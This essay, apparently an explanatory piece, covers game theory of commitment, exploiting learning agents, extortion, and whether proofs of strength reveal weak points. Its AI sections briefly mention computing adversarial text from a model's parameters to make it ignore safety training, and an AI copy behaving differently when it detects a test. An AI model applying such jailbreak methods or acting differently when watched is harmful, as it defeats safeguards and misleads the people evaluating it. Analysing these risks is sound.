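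The dispute illustrates the danger. Suppose each side can either stay flexible or commit to demanding the whole surplus, which means 70 for A or 60 for B. We assume that two flexible agents split the surplus evenly. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 55, 45 | 40, 60 |
| A commits to 70 | 70, 30 | 40, 30 (a fight) |

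Committing never leaves A worse off. A gets 70 instead of 55 by committing if B is flexible, and 40 either way if B has committed. The same is true of B, so both commit, and they fight even though neither has any secrets. In Chicken, a crash is far worse than swerving, so a driver who expects the other to commit has a reason to hold back. That reason disappears here because each side knows the other's walk-away point and can demand everything down to it. If the demands were slightly more modest, giving way would be better than fighting, and each side would again have some reason to hold back.

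Kokotajlo adds that an agent commits "first" if it does so before it learns of the other's commitment or works it out by reasoning, regardless of which agent acted earlier by the clock. Agents would gain as a group from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing early, when it knows less. He imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, and when they meet years later they end up in all-out war.

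One objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, that others might find it easier to believe, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and was not certain that the problem is big.

Nobody seems to have a complete solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent AI system should avoid predicting the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small clash between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

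Committing first brings no advantage in some games, but in others it does. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study agents that can publish programs that nobody, including their creators, can stop. In their simplest example, one player chooses whether to hand over a coin, and the other then chooses whether to start a nuclear war that destroys both. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin because the second player would not start the war. If the second player can publish a program that starts the war automatically if the coin is withheld, the first player hands it over.

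Landis and Schwartzbach also compared two escrow services, which hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, the seller can use such a program to force the buyer to dispute a delivery that arrived, and the buyer loses a deposit. In the other, which does the same job, commitments do not change the outcome. The design of a negotiation can therefore protect a predictable agent, although checking whether a given design does so is computationally hard in general.

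### Agents that learn from experience

An agent that learns as it goes can be just as predictable. Computer scientists often judge learning rules by regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the single best action throughout. Under a no-regret rule, the average gap per round shrinks towards zero over many rounds, whatever the other side does. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites research which found that most advertisers bidding on Bing behaved roughly as if they used such rules.

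Many common no-regret rules are mean-based, meaning the agent nearly always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. Braverman and colleagues showed how a seller can exploit this. In their example, scaled up here, a seller offers one item a day for 1,200 days. The item is worth 25 to the buyer on half the days, 50 on a quarter and 100 on the rest. The buyer can bid or stay out, and keeps a separate total of its payoffs from bidding at each value.

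The seller gives the item away for the first 600 days and charges 100 after that. On days when the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the buyer still loses nothing by bidding. On days when it is worth 50, the buyer gained 50 each time during the free period and now loses 50 each time, so the total gain from bidding doesn't fall to zero until the last day. On days when it is worth 25, the buyer gained 25 each time and now loses 75, so the buyer stops bidding on those days around day 800. The seller collects 100 a day for 200 days and then 100 on half of the remaining 400 days, for a total of 40,000. The best fixed price would have brought in 30,000.

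With a larger menu of possible bids, the seller can take almost the full 60,000 that the items are worth to the buyer. The same scheme works for any distribution of the buyer's values, so the seller needs to know only how the buyer learns. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extended the result to several buyers competing for the item.

The same scheme works in the dispute, where A is again like a seller. Suppose the dispute recurred every day with a new cost for B, and B used a mean-based rule. A could then average close to 70 without learning r, so B would gain almost nothing from keeping r secret. Against a B that keeps r secret and responds optimally to a single offer, A would average 55.6.

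Braverman and colleagues explain that a buyer may go on paying 100 for something worth 50 because it cannot know whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly. If the buyer never bids more than the item is worth, the seller's best revenue in the example falls to 35,000. A better defence is for the buyer to check, on days when the item is worth 50, whether it would have done better by copying its own behaviour on days when the item was worth 25. A buyer that made this check would have quit at about day 800. Against such a buyer, the seller can do no better than a fixed price.

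### What better learning rules can and cannot prevent

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied the same weakness in games generally. In the game below, adapted from theirs, a leader picks a row and a learner picks a column at the same time. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
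| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader announced a fixed plan, even a random one, and the learner responded optimally, the leader could average no more than 0 per round. But suppose a mean-based learner plays 1,000 rounds, and the leader plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The learner settles on Left in the first half, which ends with payoff totals of 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. After the switch, Left's total falls below Right's within about five rounds, while Middle's takes the whole second half to climb back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each, or nearly 1 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

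The learner has no regret in the usual sense, since no single column would have earned it more than 0 over the 1,000 rounds. But it still missed about 495 points that Middle would have earned it while it was playing Right. A no-swap-regret rule guards against this by requiring that, for each column, no other column would have done much better on average in the rounds when the learner chose it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that the leader can't beat its best announced plan against such a learner. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) says that only no-swap-regret learners have this protection, at least in games that can be written as a table of payoffs.

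A learner that also has private information needs more protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that a leader can sometimes gain more than it would from its best announced plan unless the learner meets a stricter condition, low linear swap regret. The 2025 paper gives the first known learning rules that run at reasonable speed and provably prevent this extra gain in a wider class of games.

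The protection may also take a long time to arrive. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a game in which the leader earns 1 whenever the learner chooses Left, while the learner earns only slightly less from Left than from Right. If that difference is 0.01, a learner that chooses Left half the time has an average regret of only 0.005. Hartline's formula for a standard learning rule, with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, guarantees an average regret of no more than about 0.017 after 10,000 rounds, which doesn't rule out a learner that still chooses Left every time.

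Even an agent that follows a perfect no-swap-regret rule can be exploited by an opponent that commits to a plan. The opponent can always get about as much as it would by announcing its plan first, and *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that its best approach in the long run is to play that plan in every round. If A offers 31 every day to a B with r = 30, a B that learns by any no-regret rule will come to accept, and A will get 69. A no-swap-regret rule stops A from doing better than a first mover, who already takes nearly the whole surplus.

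Two learners therefore have reason to stop learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) finds that a pair of no-swap-regret players is stable only if each already gets about what it could get by committing first. In the dispute, A would need 70 and B would need 60, but the prize is only 100. At least one of them would do better by committing, which restarts the race to commit first.

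A known learning rule can also reveal an agent's values. Hartline describes a method, developed by Nekipelov and colleagues in 2015, that estimates what an item is worth to a bidder from its bids. Suppose slightly higher bids would have won a bidder 10 more auctions for an extra 400, and slightly lower bids would have lost it 10 auctions and saved 300. If the bidder has no regret, an item must be worth between 30 and 40 to it. The range widens if the bidder has some regret. The seller knows what each alternative bid would have won and cost, so a bidder with a known learning rule may disclose its reservation value unintentionally.

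### Extortion in repeated games

A long-running relationship can favour an agent that never adapts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that when this game is repeated endlessly, one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that this player needs to remember only the previous round.

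An extortionate version ensures that the player gains, say, three times as much above the payoff of 1 as its opponent does. With these payoffs, the extorter can follow this recipe:

- If both cooperated in the last round, it cooperates 11 times in 13.
- If it cooperated and the opponent defected, it cooperates half the time.
- If it defected and the opponent cooperated, it cooperates 7 times in 26.
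- If both defected, it defects.

An opponent that always cooperates averages 1.91, and the extorter averages 3.73. The opponent cannot do better by changing its play, because the two averages rise together, the extorter's three times as fast, and full cooperation already brings both as high as they can go. An opponent that adapts to improve its own payoff can therefore end up cooperating in every round and getting less than a third of the gains.

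People also give in to some extent. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computers that used extortionate or generous strategies of this kind. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and the people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extorters averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid. This result fits the argument about commitment, since people have little reason to hope a computer will relent if they hold out.

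If the extorter instead knows that its opponent will keep defecting until the gains are equal, extortion earns it only 1 per round. It does better by cutting its multiple from three to one. This turns its strategy into tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and lets both players average 3. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in this game.

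### Refusing some of the time

B could be just as unbending in the dispute and refuse every demand above 55. But A may sincerely disagree about what is fair, and then the two are certain to fight, which wastes 30. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested the less drastic rule of accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

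His example is a prisoner's dilemma over four rounds, in which two agents can each get 12 by cooperating throughout or 8 by never cooperating. An agent that accepts a deal worth 9 to itself and 14 to the other will receive only such offers from anyone who knows this about it. If it accepts 10 when the other side gets 11, the other side gains nothing by making the offer, because it would have got 12 from the fair deal. Both still do better than with no deal.

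Yudkowsky later put the idea in terms of probabilities, which suits a final demand that B can only accept or refuse. Suppose A demands D for itself and B accepts with probability p. A gets D if B accepts and 40 if they fight, so its average is

40 + p(D − 40).

For this to stay below the fair 55, p must be less than 15/(D − 40). B publishes that it will accept slightly less often than this:

| A's demand | B accepts slightly less than | A's average | B's average |
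|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | (always accepts) | 55 | 45 |
| 60 | 75% | just under 55 | 37.5 |
| 65 | 60% | just under 55 | 33 |
| 70 | 50% | just under 55 | 30 |

A can't gain by demanding more than 55, so a self-interested A demands 55 and there is no fight. B can also safely publish its reservation value, r, because A will offer r plus half the surplus whatever r is.

The odds have to be the same when A has already bound itself to its demand, because if B gave way to commitments, A would have a reason to make one. In Chicken, a driver following the same rule swerves slightly less than 10 times in 11 when he sees the other driver throw her steering wheel out of the window. She then averages just below the 0 she would get if both swerved, so she should keep her wheel.

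If the other driver throws out her wheel anyway, a driver who follows this rule averages about −18, compared with −10 if he always swerves. On these numbers, the rule is worthwhile only if it deters more than about 45% of the drivers who would otherwise throw out their wheels.

### When the two sides honestly disagree

Suppose A sincerely believes that 60 is fair because a fight would hurt A less than B. B must still refuse slightly more than a quarter of the time, because if it made an exception for sincere demands, A would gain by becoming sincere or seeming so. The fights waste 7.5 on average, and almost all of that loss falls on B, whose average drops from 45 to 37.5. A averages about 55 whether or not it insists on 60.

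That is also a weakness of the rule, because A loses almost nothing by insisting and may do so out of pride or in the hope that B will relent. B can give A a stronger reason to compromise by refusing more often. If B accepted a demand of 60 only 60% of the time, A would average 52 and B 36.

Less of the prize would be wasted if the two sides could give up a small part of it without fighting. B could accept 40 on condition that A gives slightly more than 5 to a charity that neither of them cares about, which would leave A with just under 55.

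One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed that each side should get what the other considers fair for it, which would be 55 for A and 40 for B. Others objected that this removes the small penalty for unfairness. A's payoff would depend only on B's standard, so A would lose nothing by claiming that B deserved 31.

*Cooperative Oracles* gives a more general version of the rule. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and if the sets meet certain conditions, both players accept at least one outcome. In one example, full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, but each player thinks that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that the other's payoff fall by a further 0.1 for every unit by which its own falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, so they lose 23% of the gains from cooperation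 through their disagreement, instead of all of them.

The rule also depends on what A gets by fighting, because B used that figure, 40, to work out its odds. If A can persuade B that a fight would cost A nothing, B will believe that a fight is worth 50 to A and will accept a demand of 60 every time. A therefore has the same reason to exaggerate its strength as B had at the start, so B should rely only on figures that A has proved.

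B can also abuse the rule by publishing a self-serving standard of fairness. If B announces that it deserves 59 and will refuse anything less, it has in effect committed first, and an A that always chooses the best response will concede 59. An A with its own rule would accept a demand of 59 just under 52% of the time, so B would average less than 45 and would do better to ask for 45.

### Which procedures are safe to publish

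The table compares B's results when r = 30 is public and A can make a final demand. The last column shows B's results when A insists on 60 regardless of what B has published.

| Procedure that B publishes | A's best demand | B's payoff | B's payoff if A insists on 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything better than a fight | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Learn by a no-regret rule over many disputes | about 70 | about 30 | about 40 |
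| Refuse any demand above 55 | 55 | 45 | 30 |
| Refuse demands above 55 just often enough to make them unprofitable | 55 | 45 | 37.5 |

B can safely publish either kind of refusal, but the probabilistic kind costs B less when A is stubborn. Compared with accepting everything, refusing probabilistically costs B 2.5 if A sincerely insists on 60 and gains B 15 if A is opportunistic and will take whatever it can get. With these numbers, it is the better policy if more than about one A in seven is opportunistic.

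The two procedures that respond to whatever A does are safe only when A cannot commit first. If B has to publish a learning rule for a series of disputes, a no-swap-regret rule is safer than a mean-based one, but B should also set a minimum and never learn to accept offers below it.

B also has to convince A that it will follow the rule. When A demands 60, B gets 40 by accepting and 30 by refusing, so B has a reason to accept every time and claim that the random draw came out that way. A cannot tell from one acceptance whether B has cheated. A lottery that both sides can watch would solve this problem, and programs that can read each other might too. But if B can secretly replace the rule when a demand comes in, A has good reason to treat B as an agent that accepts anything better than a fight.

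## When proof of strength also reveals where to attack

So far we have assumed that B can prove its reservation value without revealing anything else. In practice, evidence often reveals more than its owner wants. For example, an army that lets foreign officers count its guns also shows them which positions have none.

### An inspection that shows too much

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. Two countries are on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 makes a final offer, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong.

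Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 5, and country 2 wins a war 80% of the time if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. A strong country 2 then accepts nothing below 75, and a weak one accepts anything from 35 up. If country 1 offers 75, it keeps 25 for certain. If it offers 35, it keeps 65 when country 2 is weak but fights a war worth 15 to it on average when country 2 is strong. The low offer is better on average when the chance that country 2 is strong is below 80%. At even odds, country 1 offers 35, and war breaks out whenever country 2 is strong.

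If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing anything else, there would be no war. A strong country 2 would get an offer of 75, which is what war is worth to it, and an offer slightly above 75 would give it a reason to show the proof. Country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness.

Now suppose country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 thinks each place equally likely. Country 1 can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. If it picks the right place, it gains 5 and country 2 loses 15, but if it picks the wrong one, it loses 8. Without knowing which place is weak, country 1 would lose 1.5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't. But inspectors who come to assess the army will also see the weak point.

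A strong country 2 that admits the inspectors gets its offer of 75 but loses 15 to the attack, leaving it with 60. It gets 75 by staying silent and fighting, so it stays silent, and war follows even though proof was available and free. A weak country 2 also stays silent, because inspection would leave it with 20 instead of 35.

With these figures, an attack is worthwhile as soon as country 1 is more than about 62% sure of the location, so the inspectors don't have to find the exact spot.

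### The same weak point in the dispute over 100

Suppose B has such a weak point in the running example, with the same gains and losses, and any proof of r exposes it. Suppose also that A generously splits the surplus evenly once it knows r. B then gets 30 + r/2 from the settlement but loses 15 to the attack, which leaves 15 + r/2.

| B's reservation value, r | r is secret and A makes a final offer | B proves r, with no weak point | B proves r and exposes its weak point |
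|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| 20 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| 30 | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 40 |

Every type of B now does worse by disclosing, even though A divides the surplus fairly. The type that loses least, r = 35, loses 2.5. On average, B gets 30 instead of 37.8 and A gets 60 instead of 55.6, so together they get 90 instead of 93.4. Disclosure ends all the fighting, but the sneak attack takes 15 from B and gives A 5, and the lost 10 is more than the fights wasted on average.

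Disclosure can hurt B because proving r also reveals the location of its weak point. If B could prove r alone, the third column would apply and no type would lose. Even when B must reveal both, types with r between 20 and 50 would still gain from disclosing if the attack did only 5 in damage to B. No type gains once the damage exceeds 12.5.

Bundling also keeps silence from unraveling. In the arbitration example, the unraveling began with the strongest B. If proving its strength also exposes its weak point, that B gets 40 by disclosing and 45 by staying silent, so it has no reason to go first. Proving only a range doesn't help if it requires the same inspection, because proving a range gained B at most 12.5.

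B cannot credibly deter the attack by threatening to abandon the settlement unless it has bound itself to retaliate. With r = 30, B gets 45 by keeping the settlement and 30 by fighting, and neither choice recovers the 15 it has lost. A knows that B does better by not retaliating.

### When the strength is the secret

In the example so far, strength and the weak point are separate facts revealed by the same evidence. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) studies a harder case, in which a country's strength comes from a plan that works best if the enemy doesn't expect it.

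In this example, country 2 can attack along the coast or over the hills, and country 1 must choose which route to guard. Only country 2 knows whether it has a good route over the hills. The table gives country 2's chance of winning, with figures that fit a simplified version of Lindsey's model.

| | Country 1 guards the coast | Country 1 guards the hills |
|---|---|---|
| Strong country 2 attacks over the hills | 80% | 40% |
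| Weak country 2 attacks along the coast | 20% | 40% |

Each side again loses 5 from war, but now the two sides split the gains from avoiding war evenly if country 2 proves its type. A strong country 2 would get 40 in that settlement and a weak one 20. Suppose only one country in ten is strong. In equilibrium, country 1 makes no serious offer and guards the coast three times out of four. A strong country 2 always fights, because surprise makes war worth 65 to it. A weak one expects 20 whether it proves its type or fights. It fights about 22% of the time, hoping that country 1 is guarding the hills.

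War breaks out 30% of the time, and in two wars out of three the country that chose to fight is the weak one. Unlike in Fearon's model, country 1 therefore can't infer strength from a willingness to fight. It could prevent the wars by offering 35, but the offer would go mostly to weak countries that would otherwise often settle for 20. Lindsey finds that war becomes rare when surprise is worth very little, because country 2 then discloses, and when it is worth a great deal, because country 1 then offers enough to avoid the risk.

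A more precise inspection would not solve this problem, because country 1 would guard the route over the hills once it saw proof that the route is good. In 1945, American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan before using it. They rejected the idea partly because Japan could have moved American prisoners near likely targets or concentrated its fighters against the bombers. Lindsey also cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, in which nearly three-quarters of the surprises concerned the direction or place of attack.

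Proof of strength can still work when the other side can't use what it learns. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, about 24,000 Confederate soldiers surrounded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff, so a Confederate general took him on a ride along the lines and let him count the guns. Wilder surrendered. He had seen where the enemy was, but he had too few men to take advantage of that.

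### Inspectors and arms control

Governments face this problem whenever they negotiate limits on weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle like Fearon's. Arms races are expensive, so both sides would be better off agreeing on the result in advance, yet they rarely do. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a government could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

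In their model, an agreement requires that inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather use the information to attack. If inspections gave away nothing useful in a war, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. When militarily useful secrets are kept in the same buildings as the weapons, there may be no level of inspection that meets both requirements.

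Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

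American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which is the inference that drives unraveling. That inference fails when an innocent government also has a reason to refuse, and here it contributed to the 2003 invasion. Gregory Koblentz, whose research Coe and Vaynman rely on, found no evidence for the common view that Saddam instead kept up the ambiguity to deter Iran, and a good deal of evidence against it.

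A state may also want to hide weakness from an ally. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed what the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because spies could easily see whether a shipyard was building one, so no country had to admit inspectors.

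The Soviet Union and the United States later agreed on a narrower form of proof. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Some cheating remained possible, but both sides judged the risk acceptable.

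Another option is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the inspector to report cheating and keep everything else secret. After the CIA's involvement in Iraq, a government could reasonably doubt that an inspector would keep its secrets.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This doesn't show that fear of inspection caused that much of the spending, but they quote documents from several governments that state the fear explicitly. A 1951 CIA report, for example, warned that more thorough inspections would reduce Soviet concealment but reveal more American secrets.

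### What an AI system's code would give away

Coe and Vaynman remark that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons because warships are large and distinctive. Software can't be counted from a distance, so an AI system may have to reveal its code to prove something about itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn in an earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), that this could recreate the weak-point problem. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. If no separate part of the network holds the fact in question, the system can prove that fact only by revealing all its parameters.

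Full access to an AI system's parameters makes its weaknesses much easier to find. An attacker who can only send messages has to guess what might mislead the system, and the owner may notice and cut them off, whereas one who has the parameters can calculate which changes to a message push the system towards a chosen answer and test a private copy as often as they like. Researchers have used this method on openly available language models to find strings of text that make the models ignore their safety training. Some of these strings also worked on models whose parameters were secret, so secrecy gives only partial protection.

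In the dispute, A could rehearse against a copy of B. It could make the copy repeated offers until it found r, then search for an argument that persuaded the copy to accept less than r. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment accepted loss-making contracts even without such pressure.

Yet the parameters are poor evidence of resolve. Nobody can reliably tell from a large network's parameters what it would refuse in every situation. A can test the copy, but only in situations A thinks of, and the copy may behave differently when it detects a test. B's reservation value may also depend on facts outside the network, such as how much its owner would lose in a fight. An AI system that hands over its parameters may therefore expose its weak points without proving its strength, a worse outcome than country 2's.

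Narrower proofs are feasible today for some facts. If an auditor signs a statement of B's fighting cost, standard cryptographic methods let B prove that the signed figure is below 15 without revealing the figure or anything else in the accounts. This proof would serve as the certificate, described earlier, that r is above 35, but it would be only as reliable as the auditor.

Proofs about the network itself are less developed. Cryptographers can prove that a particular hidden network produced a particular answer, though the proof takes far more computing than the answer did. Each proof covers only one answer, so it doesn't show that the network would refuse every offer below its reservation value r. No one can yet prove a claim of that kind about a large language model.

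B's owner could avoid the difficulty by moving the limit out of the network and into a small separate program that checks every deal and blocks any below a stated minimum. A could read that program without seeing the network, much as the sensor checked missiles at the factory gate. B would still have to prove that the program was running and that nothing could bypass it. Even then, A would learn only that B's system can't sign a worse deal today, and the owner might prefer to replace the program rather than fight.

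## Disclosure in exchange for a binding promise, and whether AI systems would use it

So far, B has revealed its private fact r before A decided how to use it. B could instead reveal r only if A has already committed to a particular settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents able to make this exchange always have an efficient agreement available that neither side can gain by abandoning. Their result extends an older idea about computer programs that read each other's code.

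### Programs that read each other

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied a version in which each player submits a program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

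Suppose two players each submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both players then get 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The players need no court or future meetings, because the code they submitted already binds them.

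This program is fragile, since one extra space in the other program's code is enough to make it defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a sturdier one. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one, so nobody can exploit it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of it cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, which isn't obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

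Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program uses simulation instead. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. When two copies meet, they simulate each other in a chain that ends when one cooperates without simulating, after about 100 steps on average, and every program in the chain then cooperates too. A program that always defects gets 5 only 1% of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.04 on average, which is much less than a copy would get.

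All of these programs assume that everyone knows the payoffs. In the dispute over the prize of 100, A doesn't know r, so A can't write a program that offers B a suitable share unless B reveals something.

### Disclosing only to a bound counterpart

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each agent a device with two rules. One rule chooses the agent's action and the other decides whether it discloses its type, and both depend on which device the other agent has chosen. In the dispute, A and B might agree on devices that work as follows:

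- Each device checks whether the other agent is running the agreed device.
- If it is, B's device proves r, and both sides carry out the settlement agreed for that r, for example B's reservation value plus half the surplus.
- If it isn't, B's device discloses nothing and the two sides fight.

When r = 30, B gets 45 by running its device and 30 by refusing. Across B's possible values of r, A averages 55 by running its device and 40 by refusing, so neither gains by switching. Each device checks the other's identity instead of waiting for the other to keep its side of the bargain, because if both waited, neither would start.

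The theorem gives the exact conditions under which an agreement can be an equilibrium of this kind. The agreement must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan produces its payoffs. The plan can depend on everyone's types and on a random draw that all agents see. The agreement must also be interim individually rational, which means that every type of every agent expects at least as much from it as from its best response to the other agents' punishment. For an agent j of type t_j, this is

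x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, a_j, τ)].

Here x_j is what j expects from the agreement, a_j is an action that j could choose, τ is the punishment, u_j is j's payoff when everyone's types are t, and E averages over the types that the other agents might have. In the dispute, the punishment is a fight. The conditions then require that B's share is at least r for every r, that A's share averages at least 40, and that the shares total at most 100.

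The average E appears because an agent that refuses the agreement does not learn the others' types. Some punishments work only if the punisher's private information stays hidden. In the example of the country with a weak point, suppose that country 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that an even split of the savings from peace gives it 80 if it is strong and 40 if it is weak. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to this split and to leaving the weak point alone. If country 1 refuses, it learns nothing and gets a war worth 35 on average, so it will accept any agreement worth more than 35.

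According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, devices that Peters and Szentes studied in 2012 also disclose types and punish agents that don't, but they disclose to everybody. In the example, country 1 would then learn where the weak point was even if it refused the agreement, and would gain 5 by attacking it during the war. It would accept nothing worth less than 40, so the most country 2 could average would fall from 65 to 60.

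DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a program that does the same job without requiring the other side to run an exact copy. It extends Oesterheld's program by simulating both what the other program would disclose and what it would do. Because the program sometimes cooperates without checking, a cheater can gain a small amount. If it cooperates this way with probability ε and the largest payoff in the game is u, the cheater gains at most u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1). With ε at 1% and a largest payoff of 100, that is about 2.

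### Why hidden values no longer prevent a deal

Suppose a seller's minimum price and a buyer's maximum price are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and each person knows only their own figure. A theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) implies that no procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen if both sides are free to stay out and nobody else puts in money.

To see why, suppose such a procedure exists. A buyer whose maximum is v trades whenever the seller's minimum is below v, so she trades with probability v/100. A buyer whose maximum is 1 higher could pretend that hers is v, trade as often at the same prices, and gain 1 more from each trade. To keep buyers honest, the procedure must therefore raise their expected gain by v/100 for each extra unit of v. These increases add up to v²/200, which averages 16.7 over all buyers. For the same reason, the seller's gain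 must also average 16.7. Keeping both honest therefore requires a combined gain of 33.3 on average, but the trades produce only 16.7.

If the buyer can prove her maximum, and the seller requires the proof before trading, she can't misstate it. They can then make every worthwhile trade and split the gain evenly, which gives each 8.3 on average. Exchanging devices lets them do this without either going first.

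DiGiovanni and Clifton built on a theorem by Françoise Forges (2013). In her model, agents also have devices that depend on each other, but they cannot prove their types. Her agreements must therefore ensure that no type does better by posing as another. In the dispute, A and B can then rule out fights only by giving every type of B the same share. That share must be at least 50, or the strongest types would rather fight. If B can prove its type, its share can rise with r, and A can average anything up to 70. Proof therefore makes peace easier for A to accept, but it also adds peaceful agreements that are worse for B.

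The advantage of proof is clearer when the secret is B's strength. In the earlier example, where B wins either 80% or 40% of the time, war must break out at least a third of the time if B can't prove its strength, even with Forges's devices. Devices that offer a binding settlement in exchange for proof can prevent every war.

### What share B can expect

The theorem shows which agreements are possible but does not single one out. A device that gives B only r + 1 meets both conditions, and so does one that leaves A with 41. The table shows what B and A each get if the device promises B a fixed share of the surplus.

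| B's promised share of the surplus | B's payoff if r = 10 | B's payoff if r = 30 | B's payoff if r = 50 | B's average | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 33 | 51 | 33 | 67 |
| 26% | 23 | 37.8 | 52.6 | 37.8 | 62.2 |
| 48% | 34 | 44.4 | 54.8 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| 50% | 35 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| None: r stays secret and A makes a final offer | 35 | 35 | 50 | 37.8 | 55.6 |

Both sides do better on average than under secrecy if B's share is between about 26% and 48%. But the weakest type of B still needs 50%, so no fixed share suits both A and every type of B if B already knows its r when the two sides negotiate the device.

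Weak types can't protect themselves by declining the device. Suppose it promises 30% and A makes a final offer to any B that declines. If A kept offering 35, types with r below about 24 would prefer to decline. But A can infer that only weak types would decline, so it lowers its offer to 24. Even the weakest type gets 25 from the device, so every type accepts the device, and the weakest gets 10 less than under secrecy. The unraveling described earlier can therefore happen with conditional disclosure too.

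A more flexible agreement avoids this. The settlement can vary with r in any way that meets the two conditions. For example, the device could give 35 to every B with r up to 35 and split the surplus evenly with types that have higher r. B then averages 41.1 and A averages 58.9. Each gains 3.3 on average over secrecy, and no type of B does worse.

If A can bind itself first, it has no reason to offer this, since it does better by promising r + 1, as described earlier. Conditional disclosure removes the waste and protects B from A breaking its promise, but B's share still depends on which side can hold out for the device it prefers.

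### Letting copies do the inspecting

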